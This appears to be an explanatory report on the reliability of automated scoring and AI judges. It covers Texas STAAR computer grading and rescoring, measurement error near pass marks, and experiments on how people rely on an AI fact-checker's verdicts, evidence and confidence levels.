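Districts and parents can ask for a person to rescore an answer. The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) puts the fee at $50, which the district pays only if the score stays the same. Rescoring can't lower a score. Menchaca reports that requests on reading tests grew from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. The agency raised more than 13,300 scores in 2026, equal to about 21% of requests.

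Districts choose which answers to send for rescoring, so that 21% doesn't measure the engine's error rate. Ordinary disagreement between the engine and human scorers would also produce a similar figure. If the engine's ideas score differs from a human one 46% of the time, equally often in each direction, re-marking random essays would raise 23% of the scores even if the engine were unbiased. San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026) reports the agency's preferred figure, that scores changed on fewer than 0.5% of all written reading answers. This doesn't measure the error rate either, because nobody asked for a review of most of the other answers.

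People had given the original score in 42% of the 2026 corrections, so removing the engine would not end the corrections. That share is higher than the 28% of answers people scored in 2024, but this doesn't show that they mark worse than the engine, since they receive the harder answers.

The third-grade results from 2025 are harder to explain as ordinary disagreement. Dallas submitted about 450 tests for rescoring, and 85% received higher scores, nearly 40% of them by four or more points on a ten-point scale. Statewide, scores rose on about 70% of the third-grade tests that districts submitted. Careful selection by districts may partly explain these high rates, but a fault in that year's third-grade scoring seems likely.

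In July 2025, a Texas court ruled against districts that had challenged the engine. Chief Justice Scott Brister wrote that rescoring can show whether the engine and a person agreed, but not necessarily which was right. That is true of a single essay, but rescoring thousands could reveal whether the engine is too harsh, though only if the agency also recorded the cases where the second scorer would have given a lower score. The agency could record these without lowering anyone's score.

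### One point below the cut score

Marking is only one source of error in an exam score. A pupil might also have slept badly or met a passage on an unfamiliar subject. Testing bodies summarise these random errors in the standard error of measurement (SEM), which is the standard uncertainty of one pupil's score:

SEM = SD × √(1 − reliability)

SD is the standard deviation of all pupils' scores. Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between pupils. With an SD of 10 and a reliability of 0.91, the SEM is 10 × √0.09, or 3 points.

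Suppose the cut score is 70 and a pupil gets 69. Her 95% interval runs from about 63 to 75. If the errors are roughly normal and nothing else is known about her, there is about a 37% chance that her true score, the average she would get over many equivalent tests, is 70 or more. She would have about a 41% chance of passing another such test. For a pupil who gets 64, the chance that the true score is 70 or more is only about 2%.

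The SEM does not cover errors that all pupils share, such as an engine that takes two points off everybody.

A small change in score near the pass mark can matter a lot to a pupil. At Thomas Jefferson High School in Dallas, re-marking raised the scores on 22 of 59 tests and moved seven pupils from a fail to a pass in English. The Dallas Morning News reports that some of them avoided a remedial class and that one could stay in a basketball period.

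Texas will treat such cases differently from the 2027–28 school year, when a new test, the Student Success Tool, replaces STAAR, according to the Texas Education Agency's *House Bill 8 Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). If one more point on a written answer would lift a pupil to the next performance level in reading, the agency must have the answer rescored automatically and free of charge. This resembles a guard band, but it triggers rescoring instead of moving the limit.

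The rule will help families who would never have appealed. But two fair markings of an essay's ideas typically differ by about one point, so a one-point margin is narrow, and pupils two points short will still have to appeal. A re-mark cannot correct for an unlucky choice of questions or a bad day. Since the rule checks only pupils just below a cut, it will not correct undeserved passes.

### What pupils, parents and schools are told

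For each answer the engine scores, the agency has a probability for every possible score and a confidence percentile. It also knows whether a person read the answer and how often people disagree when scoring that question. The agency says a pupil's report contains the total points, a scale score and a performance level, and that schools also get the average points for each question. A family can't tell from these figures how far off the score could be, or whether an appeal is worth $50. The principal at Thomas Jefferson doubted that parents at his school, most of whom have low incomes, would risk the money.

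There are good reasons to give a single grade. A school has to decide whether a pupil takes the remedial class, and a range of 63 to 75 does not settle that. The same cut score for everyone is easy to check and hard to adjust for a favoured pupil. The score is also the best single estimate from the test, and for most pupils the whole range lies on one side of the cut. Printing their ranges could lead to thousands of appeals that would change nothing.

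A range is most useful when somebody compares scores. If a pupil gets 69 one year and 72 the next on tests with a standard error of measurement of 3 points, the difference has a standard uncertainty of √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points, so the three-point gain is weak evidence that the pupil improved. A pupil just below the passing score would also learn from the range that she nearly passed, which the label "did not meet" hides.

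The two can appear together. The agency could keep one performance level for decisions, print the range beside the score, and add a note only where a re-mark could change the level. For the pupil with 69, the report might read:

> Your score is 69, and the passing score is 70. On another day, with similar questions, you would probably have scored between 65 and 73. A computer scored your essay. Because you were one point short of passing, a person will now mark it again for free.

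The range in this note is plus or minus one standard uncertainty of the difference between two tests, so about two thirds of scores on a second test should fall within it. The note should leave out the engine's confidence percentile, because a parent could easily mistake "8th percentile" for a rating of the essay's quality.

Schools need a different kind of range. An SEM of 3 shrinks to 0.17 points in the average score of 300 pupils, and a harsh engine can easily matter more. Texas turns test results into a single grade from A to F for each school and district, and five consecutive failing grades at one campus can lead to a state takeover of its district. Michelle Rinehart, a superintendent in West Texas, complained to The Dallas Morning News that the system makes no allowance for error. In September 2026, The Texas Tribune reported that one district would rise from 79 to 80, which earns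 a B, after experts gave more credit for very short typed answers. The engine had not scored any of those answers, so school grades would need a margin of error even if people marked every essay.

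## Fact-checkers shown an AI's verdict and confidence

Texas uses its scoring engine's confidence to help decide which answers a person marks. An operator could also show a judge's confidence to the person marking, so that they know how far to trust its verdict. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) studied both uses. Sending uncertain items to people improved accuracy, but people who saw the judge's verdict with its reasoning or confidence did worse on the items the judge got wrong.

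### Sending uncertain sentences to people

The task was to decide whether a sentence from a chatbot's answer was accurate. Jain and colleagues took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence, and their majority label served as the reference.

The judge was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, trained to split a sentence into claims, search the web, select quotations, explain whether they support each claim, and give a verdict. Jain and colleagues ran it 50 times on every sentence and discarded runs in the wrong format, which left about 33 per sentence. The judge's verdict was the majority verdict of those runs, and its confidence was the share of runs that agreed with the majority. Because there were two possible verdicts, confidence ranged from 50% to 100%. In this study, confidence tracked accuracy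 fairly well.

The judge was right on 87.7% of the sentences. For comparison, 475 people recruited through Prolific, a website for research participants, rated the same sentences without AI help. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority rating for each sentence was right 80.6% of the time. (An appendix gives 84.7% for the majority, which is still below the judge.)

People did better than the judge on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less. There the judge was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. If people decide those sentences and the judge decides the rest, the gain over the judge alone is

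gain = s × (h − a)

where s is the share of items sent to people, and h and a are the accuracy of the people and of the judge on those items. Here it is 0.146 × (71.3 − 60.5), or 1.6 points, which brings the combined accuracy to 89.3%.

That is about 30 more correct sentences. Each of the 280 needed five or six ratings, and raters completed about 25 an hour, so each extra correct sentence took roughly two hours of work. The 89.3% is probably a little too high, because Jain and colleagues picked the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the result. A range of other thresholds below 74% also beat the judge alone, so the gain does not depend on that exact threshold. But unlike the abstention rules described earlier, the threshold does not guarantee a particular error rate.

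### Ten ways to show the judge's work

In a second wave, Jain and colleagues tested whether the judge could help people with the sentences it was unsure about. They divided people into ten groups of about 72. One group worked without the judge's output, and the other nine saw different parts of it. "Evidence" means the quotations the judge selected, which always appeared with the search results they came from. The confidence appeared as a word and a number, such as "low (65%)". In the debate condition, raters saw two full write-ups, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not.

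The table shows how accurate individual raters were on the 280 sentences, compared with the group that worked alone. The figures marked "about" are converted from the paper's regression coefficients.

| What raters saw | Sentences the judge got right | Sentences the judge got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the judge | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | no clear change | no clear change |
| Evidence | better (79.3%) | no clear change (64.0%) |
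| Evidence and reasoning | better | no clear change |
| Evidence, reasoning and confidence | better | no clear change |
| Verdict | better | no clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | better | worse (about 53%) |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | better (86%) | worse (about 43%) |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | better (84%) | worse (about 46%) |
| Debate | no clear change | no clear change |

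The drops in the last column reflect over-reliance, which means following a verdict when it is wrong. They occurred even though both the instructions and the display warned raters that the judge could be mistaken. Raters also showed under-reliance, which means rejecting a verdict when it is right. Even those who saw the full display were wrong on about 15% of the sentences the judge got right.

Evidence alone was the only display that clearly raised raters' overall accuracy, from 67.3% to 73.3%. Adding the judge's reasoning and verdict helped more when the judge was right, but the judge was wrong on 40% of these sentences. Gains on the sentences it got right added about nine points to overall accuracy, and losses on the rest took away more than six, so raters ended up at 69.8%. The same display would do much better on sentences where the judge is nearly always right, but an operator could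 simply accept the judge's verdict on those.

Jain and colleagues offered some raters double pay if at least 80% of their ratings were correct. With this incentive, raters working alone did better on the sentences the judge had got wrong, but raters who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdict still did much worse on these sentences than those working alone.

### Why evidence worked better than verdicts

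A rater can adopt a verdict without reading anything else, but must compare a quotation with the sentence being checked to make use of it. The judge may also quote the right evidence and still reach the wrong verdict. Suppose a sentence says that a bridge opened in 1932, and the judge finds a page saying that builders finished it in 1932 and the public first crossed it in 1933. If the judge overlooks the difference, it will pass the sentence despite having found the evidence against it. A rater who sees only the quotation may notice the mistake, but one who also sees "accurate" and a fluent summary has less reason to look for it.

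People may also count the same information twice. Suppose a rater reads a web page and thinks the sentence is 70% likely to be accurate, and the judge returns "accurate" with 62% confidence. If the two opinions were independent, and both outcomes were equally likely at the start, the rater could multiply the odds (70/30 × 62/38 ≈ 3.8) and reach 79%. But if the judge relied on the same page, its verdict adds little, and the rater's estimate should stay near 70%. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that this error can make people decide worse with an AI's help than without it. In an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), radiologists made this error by treating the AI's predictions as independent of their own information. They also gave the predictions too little weight, and on average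 did no better with them.

Giving fact-checkers source documents along with an AI's verdict does not necessarily help them. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025), participants checked facts with both AI advice and supporting documents and averaged 66% accuracy, below the AI's 70%.

The result for evidence is less secure than the result for the full display. Jain and colleagues compared nine displays with the unassisted group, so one of them could easily look helpful by chance. The overall gain from evidence (p = 0.023) would not remain significant after a strict correction for nine comparisons, while the harm from verdicts with reasoning (p < 0.001) would. Evidence led to higher overall accuracy than debate and the verdict with confidence, but it did not differ clearly from most of the other displays.

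Showing evidence may still do harm, even though the study found no clear change. If the estimate for evidence is about as uncertain as the others, the data fit anything from a loss of about six points to a gain of about ten on the sentences the judge got wrong. Jain and colleagues also sorted the sentences by whether the final verdict was correct, not by whether the evidence was good, so the study can't show what happens when the quotations themselves are misleading.

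### Practised raters

Jain and colleagues then collected more ratings with the evidence display so that they could take a majority vote for each sentence. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised the combined accuracy to 91.3%. They compared this with the 89.3% from the first wave, but many of the new raters may have had practice, because anyone from the earlier experiments could take part again.

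A third wave allowed a fairer comparison. Four groups of about 470 people, drawn from the same pool, rated all 1,918 sentences at about the same time. The table shows the combined accuracy when each group's majority decides the 280 uncertain sentences.

| Who decided the 280 sentences | Accuracy on all sentences |
|---|---|
| The judge | 87.7% |
| First wave, no help | 89.3% |
| Additional raters, evidence | 91.3% |
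| Third wave, no help | 90.3% |
| Third wave, evidence | 90.5% |
| Third wave, evidence, reasoning and verdict | 89.3% |
| Third wave, the same with confidence | 88.9% |

Evidence added only 0.2 points in the third wave. Without help, raters' individual accuracy on the 280 sentences had risen from 67.3% in the second wave to 74.1%, almost as high as the 75.1% that individual raters had achieved with evidence in the additional experiment. Much of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3% may therefore have come from better raters. The third wave had fewer ratings per sentence, so its majority figures are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

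The full display with confidence now lowered accuracy overall. Individual raters who saw it were right on 70.0% of the uncertain sentences, compared with 74.1% for those without help. Someone who can already check a sentence well gains less from the judge's correct verdicts but can still be misled by its wrong ones.

Practice is a plausible explanation for the improvement, but people who did badly or disliked the task may also have been less likely to return, and some raters had done fact-checking for other teams. Whatever the cause, an operator can't assume that a display that helps new raters will still help them after several months.

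### Did the confidence figure mislead people?

The paper's abstract lists confidence among the causes of over-reliance. In the table of ten displays, raters did significantly worse on sentences the judge got wrong when they saw its verdict and confidence, but not when they saw the verdict alone. This seems to support the abstract, but two results can be nearly the same even when only one is significant.

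The regression coefficient for the verdict with confidence was −0.356 (p = 0.042). The lowest coefficient among the displays without a significant effect was −0.343. These coefficients correspond to falls from 61.5% to about 52.8% and 53.1%, respectively. To show that confidence made the difference, Jain and colleagues would have to compare the displays with each other as well as with unassisted rating.

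The other pair of displays doesn't support the idea that showing confidence made raters do worse. When raters saw evidence, reasoning and a verdict, the coefficient was −0.768 without confidence and −0.636 with it, so they did slightly better when they also saw the confidence. The order reversed in the third wave, where the coefficients for majority ratings at a threshold of 70% were −0.239 without confidence and −0.404 with it, each with a standard error of about 0.18. Neither gap is large enough to show that one display was better than the other.

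The second wave was also a weak test of whether showing confidence helps. Its raters saw only sentences with a confidence of 75% or less, and the analysis covers those at 62% or less, so raters could not learn to trust a verdict at 95% and check one at 55%. Raters in the third wave saw the full range, but only as part of the longest display. No group saw only the evidence and the confidence, which would have told them how uncertain the judge was without revealing which way it leaned.

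The experiments support the narrower claim that people follow wrong verdicts more often when the verdicts come with reasoning. To test the effect of confidence directly, researchers would need to show people the same verdicts with and without confidence figures, across the full range of confidence, and measure whether people follow confident verdicts more often than uncertain ones.

### Choosing who judges and informing the person who judges

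*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports a preregistered fact-checking experiment that separates the two uses of confidence more cleanly. People on Prolific judged whether statements were true and could search the web. Some also saw the AI's probability that the statement was true. These probabilities were calibrated and covered the whole range from 0 to 1.

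Let x be the displayed probability that a claim is true, and let V(x) be how often people who see it give the right answer. An operator who accepts the AI's answer is right with probability max(x, 1 − x). When the AI was confident, people did worse than this, even though they could have matched it by copying the AI. For example, if people who see "95% likely to be true" are right 88% of the time (an invented figure), the operator gains seven percentage points of accuracy by leaving them out. The rule is to let the AI decide wherever V(x) is below max(x, 1 − x), and to ask a person elsewhere.

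Agarwal and colleagues estimated V in a first round and tested the resulting policies in a second. The best policy let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and showed people its probability on the rest. A policy that sent people similar uncertain cases without the probability did about as well. So nearly all the value of the AI's confidence came from using it to choose whether the AI or a person judged each case.

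When people had to decide every case, showing them the probability did help, and a three-level version, like a traffic light, worked about as well as the exact number. This gives organisations that require a human decision on every case, perhaps for legal reasons, a reason to show confidence that doesn't apply to organisations free to automate some decisions.

Participants in this experiment relied on the AI too little, mostly because they were overconfident in their own information. This is compatible with the over-reliance observed at DeepMind, because a person can reject many correct verdicts and still follow some wrong ones. Stronger encouragement to trust the AI would lead people to reject fewer correct verdicts but follow more wrong ones.

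### When people do no better than the judge

Dividing the work helps only if people beat the judge on the items they receive. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared people with GPT-5-mini on tasks that included difficult science questions, long documents and spotting deception. The test items where the AI was least confident were hard for both. The AI was right on 37.7% of them and people on only 28.4%, so h − a was negative. Across all the test items, the best division of work raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, a gain too small for the study to distinguish from chance. On the deception tasks, the AI's confidence was no better than random guessing at identifying its errors.

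Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested the approach on 3,957 items from eight sets of safety-related tasks. They fitted the thresholds on some items and tested them on others, which the DeepMind study had not done. They tried 260 combinations of task, confidence signal and rater group, and counted only the best-performing rule for each. Even so, dividing the work scored on average 0.3 points lower than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

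The potential gain was much larger. People without help were right and the AI was wrong on 12.7% of the items, so a perfect rule for choosing between their verdicts would have raised accuracy from the AI's 65.3% to 78.0%. The confidence scores were not good enough to identify those items, and better calibration did not necessarily improve this.

People were also less useful as a check on the AI when it helped them. In one condition, Shi and colleagues showed raters up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet in shuffled order, each with a short rationale but without the model's confidence. On questions the model got wrong when working alone, the human majority was right 20.6% of the time with the candidates and 36.7% without them. The comparison was not a randomised experiment, but it suggests that candidate answers can mislead people even without a confidence figure. Shi and colleagues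 recommend showing evidence without answers as a promising starting point, but they did not test it.

### Saying only that the judge is unsure

An operator can also tell people that the judge was uncertain without revealing its verdict. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tried this with 198 people who looked for animals in photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. Every photograph was one that the AI had passed on to a person because it was unsure. Each participant saw some photographs under each of four conditions:

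| Message | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The AI deferred | 61.9% |
| With the AI's prediction, averaged over both conditions that showed it | 57.8% |

The last row includes the fourth condition, which gave both messages. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people concentrated harder when they knew a photograph was difficult. The prediction could do little to help, because the researchers had chosen photographs on which the AI was right exactly half the time. It still did harm. When people saw just the prediction, they were right on only 41.9% of the photographs the AI got wrong.

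People can misread a message that the judge has withheld its verdict. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested an AI that withheld some of its diagnoses and left them to clinicians. This reduced the harm from wrong predictions, but clinicians missed more conditions than they did without AI, possibly because they took a withheld diagnosis to mean that the patient did not have the condition. Only clinicians with no experience of AI showed this effect. The message should therefore state that the judge has not ruled anything out.

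### Errors that nobody checks

Neither the evidence display nor a message about uncertainty helps people catch the errors the judge makes confidently. In the DeepMind study, the judge made about 236 errors, about 111 of them among the 280 uncertain sentences. The other 125 were among the 1,638 confident sentences, which no person would have checked. Even if people had made no mistakes on the uncertain sentences, the combined accuracy could not have exceeded about 93.5%.

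An operator who divides the work this way should therefore also send human checkers a random sample of the confident verdicts, as Texas does with about a tenth of its answers. The checkers should not see the judge's verdict or know why they received an item, so that their ratings are independent. The operator can then use the ratings to estimate how often the judge's confident verdicts are wrong and decide whether the threshold needs to change.

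## People given confidence levels that are wrong

The judge in the DeepMind fact-checking study reported confidence that matched its accuracy fairly well, but many judges are overconfident. People who rely on them will sometimes see high confidence beside a wrong verdict. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) found that advice raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points when its confidence matched its correctness, but by only 2 points when it did not.

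### A scripted adviser

Each of the 184 participants tried 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. They answered each puzzle alone, then saw an adviser's answer with a phrase indicating high, moderate or slight confidence, after which they could change their own answer. The adviser was a script that gave the right answer to 10 of the 20 puzzles. This was still much more accurate than people in a pilot, who got about 26% right.

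On eight puzzles, right advice came with high confidence and wrong advice with low confidence. On seven, the script reversed these levels, and on the other five it used medium confidence. The percentages in brackets are calculated as if the paper's ratios were simple ratios of counts.

| | Confidence matched correctness | Confidence did not match |
|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy, in points (95% interval) | +20 (18 to 23) | +2 (0 to 4) |
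| Right answers abandoned after wrong advice, for each one kept | 0.14 (12%) | 0.46 (32%) |
| Wrong answers left uncorrected after right advice, for each one corrected | 0.54 (35%) | 6.29 (86%) |

The second row measures over-reliance. Wrong advice had low confidence in the first column and high confidence in the second, so people abandoned more right answers when the adviser was confident. The third row measures under-reliance. Right advice had high confidence in the first column and low confidence in the second. So in both columns, people tended to follow confident advice and ignore the rest, which helped them on eight puzzles and hurt them on seven.

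The paper's text doesn't specify how many of the eight matched puzzles came with correct advice, which matters because only correct advice is likely to raise accuracy much. A rough calculation suggests the split between correct and incorrect advice was close to even. If people start at 26% accuracy, four correct and four incorrect pieces of advice would produce a gain of about 22 points in the first column, and four correct and three incorrect pieces would produce a gain of about 2 points in the second.

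A more serious weakness is that everybody saw the same puzzles, in the same order, with the same advice. Each combination of correctness and confidence was therefore tested on only a few puzzles, and the intervals are narrow because there were many people, not many puzzles. The particular puzzles may have affected the results, since people abandoned fewer right answers when wrong advice had medium confidence (a ratio of 0.07) than when it had low confidence (0.14), which is hard to explain by confidence alone.

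The experiment also had no group that saw the advice without a confidence level. It shows that misleading confidence levels are worse than accurate ones, but not whether an operator should show confidence levels at all.

### Calibrated confidence can be useless

Fregosi and colleagues call the adviser calibrated when its right answers come with high confidence and its wrong answers with low confidence. Anyone who knew this could have used the confidence levels to identify every wrong answer on those eight puzzles. Ordinary calibrated probabilities reveal much less, because one in ten verdicts given with 90% confidence should be wrong.

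*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) simulated a calibrated adviser for a different experiment. For each question, the simulation drew a confidence between 50% and 95%, with every value equally likely, and then made the answer right with that probability. If the top third of this range is "high" confidence and the bottom third is "low", on average 12.5% of the high-confidence answers will be wrong and 57.5% of the low-confidence ones will be right. Under the definition in the puzzle experiment, 35% of the high- and low-confidence answers combined would count as miscalibrated, even though the adviser is perfectly calibrated.

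Discrimination helps a person choose between their own answer and a judge's. A judge discriminates when it gives higher confidence to its right verdicts than to its wrong ones. In this invented example, three judges each get 70 of 100 verdicts right, and the person working with them is right 60% of the time on every kind of item.

| Judge | Verdicts and stated confidence | Calibrated? | Best result for judge and person together |
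|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 at 70% (70 right) | yes | 70 |
| B | 50 at 90% (45 right), 50 at 50% (25 right) | yes | 75 |
| C | 50 at 99% (45 right), 50 at 80% (25 right) | no | 75 |

Judge A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence never changes, so the person can do no better than accept every verdict. With judge B, the person accepts the confident verdicts and decides the other cases themselves. Judge C gives the same verdicts as B and separates the reliable ones from the unreliable ones equally well, but someone who takes its "80%" at face value will accept the less reliable verdicts too and end up with 70 correct. An operator with reference labels can turn C into B by relabelling its confidence levels, but relabelling can't help with A, which has only one level.

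Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested discrimination directly. They had 110 people watch moving dots and say which of four colours was most common, once before and once after seeing a simulated AI adviser's answer and confidence. Each person worked with one of five advisers for 100 rounds and saw the right answer after every round. The table gives discrimination as AUROC (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

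| Adviser's accuracy | AUROC of its confidence | People's accuracy before advice | After advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

When the adviser's confidence was uninformative, people ended up about as accurate as the adviser. They gained much more when the confidence almost perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones, and in that case the adviser that was right only 55% of the time helped as much as the more accurate one. People still missed some of the possible benefit. The fourth adviser was right 66% of the time, so someone who followed it only when it was right, and otherwise stayed at 53% accuracy, would be right 84% of the time (0.66 + 0.34 × 0.53).

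The fitted signals in Qi and colleagues' work had AUROCs well below 0.99, so the second and third rows better indicate how much a judge's confidence can help its users.

### Learning to discount overconfidence

A person who works with judge C could learn from experience that it is right only 50% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) studied this kind of learning with 200 people, who had to decide whether an AI's answer about another display of dots was right. Participants weren't told that the display had equal numbers of each colour, so only the AI's confidence could help them decide. After each of 50 rounds, they were told whether the AI had been right.

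| AI's confidence | Accuracy in rounds 1–10 | Accuracy in rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People at first accepted 62% of the overconfident AI's wrong answers, but only 19% by the end. Reversed confidence was much harder to adapt to, and 44% of the people who saw it never learned to use it well.

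Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a simple formula. If c is the stated confidence and v is how likely the person thinks the AI is to be right, then

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w · log(c / (1 − c))

Here b is general trust and w is sensitivity to the stated confidence. After each round, both change in proportion to the gap between v and the outcome. For the overconfident AI, the average b fell from 0.62 to −1.9, while the average w rose from about 0.5 to about 2.8. People accept an answer when v is above one half, so these averages imply that the minimum stated confidence they would accept rose from about 25% to about 66%. The best minimum was about 75%, so they had corrected most of the bias.

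This result is encouraging, but the conditions were very favourable. Feedback was immediate, and the AI's confidence separated right from wrong answers so well that a perfect user would have been right 97% of the time. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) compared separate groups working with well-calibrated, overconfident and underconfident advisers. Only 26% of the people with the overconfident adviser noticed the problem. That group's rate of misusing wrong advice was 41%, compared with 28% for the group with the well-calibrated adviser.

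Overconfidence may sometimes help. *Worse AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance*, a summary by Stanford HAI, describes experiments in which exaggerating an AI's confidence improved the results. One plausible reason is that people give good advice too little weight, and exaggeration makes up for this. Exaggeration would still be a poor policy for an AI judge, because it also makes wrong verdicts more persuasive, and people who get feedback may learn to discount the judge's stated confidence.

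### People's own confidence drifts towards the AI's

To use a judge's confidence well, people also need to know how reliable they are themselves. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that seeing an AI's confidence can distort people's sense of their own reliability. The study's 270 participants predicted whether people in a census dataset earned more than $50,000. They answered 40 questions alone, 40 with an AI and 40 alone again, stating their own confidence each time. The AI was right on 80% of its questions and its stated confidence averaged 80%, while participants working alone were right on 64%.

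During the second stage, participants' average confidence in their own answers moved about 0.4 standard deviations closer to the AI's. It remained closer in the third stage, after the AI had gone, although their accuracy had not changed. The shift was weaker in groups that learned the right answer after each question. It did not clearly depend on whether the AI advised people, shared the decision with them, or made every decision while they watched.

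The drift made most participants' calibration worse. In the second stage, 201 of the 270 were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards its level took them further from their true accuracy. When the AI acted as an adviser, participants with worse-calibrated confidence rejected more of its correct answers. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) suggests an explanation from another experiment, in which people adopted the AI's answer 82% of the time when their own confidence was lowest and 36% when it was highest. A confident AI could therefore make people more confident in themselves, and so more likely to overrule it.

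The design leaves some doubt about the cause. No group went through the second stage without an AI, so practice alone may have raised people's confidence. Most participants started out less confident than the AI, so any increase would look like alignment with the AI. However, some who started out more confident than the AI became less confident, which practice does not easily explain.

### Warnings that reduce reliance on good and bad advice

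If people follow wrong verdicts too often, an obvious remedy is to make them more cautious. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested three ways of doing this with 400 people and advice from GPT-4o. One group saw a disclaimer asking them to verify the information, another saw highlighting on words to which the model had given a low probability, and a third saw an argument that supported an answer without naming it. These are the results for two difficult questions from a law school admission test, counting only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer.

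| Display | Followed good advice | Followed bad advice | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 10 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% | 14 |
| Answer not named | 58% | 37% | 21 |

The last column is Youden's J for the person's decisions to follow advice. Highlighting sharply reduced reliance on bad advice. It also reduced reliance on good advice by nearly as much, though that drop could be due to chance. The disclaimer did best on this task but showed no clear advantage when people estimated the number of beans in a jar. None of the three displays clearly improved people's accuracy on either task.

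The trade-off is clearer in the jar task. When the advice left out its final number, the share of people who moved towards good advice fell from 91% to 67%, and the share who moved towards bad advice fell from 85% to 57%. People had to work out the number themselves, and many seem to have decided it wasn't worth the effort.

Showing a confidence figure can have a similar effect. Unlike the puzzle experiment, *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) compares advice with and without the AI's confidence. People who saw the confidence followed wrong advice less often but also rejected right advice more often, and they performed no better overall. *Engaging with AI* (2025), however, reports that showing confidence helped people both follow right advice and reject wrong advice. The benefit probably depends on how well the judge's confidence separates its right verdicts from its wrong ones, and on whether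 people find the same items hard as the judge does. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier study in which people accepted confident advice more often but did not make better decisions, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI.

### Words, numbers and intervals

Fregosi and colleagues expressed confidence in words because people interpret percentages differently. Even researchers disagree, with one earlier study classing 75% as high confidence and another as medium. None of these experiments compared the same confidence shown as a word, a number and an interval. The closest is the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, in which showing three confidence levels worked about as well as showing the exact probability.

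A calculation with Srinivasan and Thomason's calibrated adviser suggests why three confidence levels can be enough. Their participants answered 67% of science questions correctly without help. The calculation assumes that this rate holds for every question and that the labels "low", "medium" and "high" each cover a third of the range from 50% to 95%.

| What the person sees and does | Accuracy |
|---|---|
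| No confidence, always follows the adviser | 72.5% |
| Exact number, follows the adviser above 67% | 75.7% |
| Three labels, follows "medium" and "high" | 75.7% |
| Three labels, follows only "high" | 73.8% |

Replacing the number with a label loses almost none of the benefit here, but more than half is lost if readers misunderstand the label. An operator who uses labels should therefore print each label's meaning beside it, such as "high: right 88 times out of 100 on items we checked".

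A higher confidence figure from one judge is no reason to prefer its verdict over another's unless somebody has calibrated both judges on the same kind of item. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players who answered questions and then revised their answers after seeing suggestions from two AI systems. In one case, one system wrongly suggested carbon with 93% confidence, and the other correctly suggested nitrogen with 87%. When players based a revision on the confidence figures, they were right only 52% of the time, though that result is imprecise because they did so in only about 2% of revisions.

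Intervals remain untested in these experiments, although they are the natural format for a grader that gives marks.

### Which tasks resemble overseeing a judge

In most of these experiments, people solved a problem themselves before they saw any advice. Someone who oversees a judge reads an answer and the judge's verdict, then decides whether the verdict should stand. Bo and colleagues point out that answering first can discourage over-reliance, so overseers may follow verdicts more often than these participants followed advice.

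*Learning to Trust* posed the overseer's question directly, but people could not check the answer and learned the truth immediately, whereas real overseers can usually check the answer but often never learn whether they were right. The participants who only watched the AI predict incomes were closer to real overseers, especially those who got no feedback. But they could not intervene, so their results show how watching affects confidence, not how many errors an overseer would catch.

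The studies that used puzzles, law questions and jars are less like oversight. They show how people react to a confidence label or a warning, but the puzzle adviser was wrong half the time and the law advice about half the time. If a judge is wrong in one of every twenty verdicts, its overseer has far fewer chances to discover that the judge's confidence is misleading, and more reason to stop checking.

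Operators can provide some of the missing feedback by mixing in items with settled labels and showing the overseer the right verdict immediately afterwards. But if a judge is right only 75% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, an overseer needs feedback on about 33 such verdicts before the shortfall is twice its standard uncertainty. The operator could fix the problem faster by measuring the shortfall on a calibration set and correcting the confidence before anyone sees it.

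## Training a model on rewards marked as uncertain

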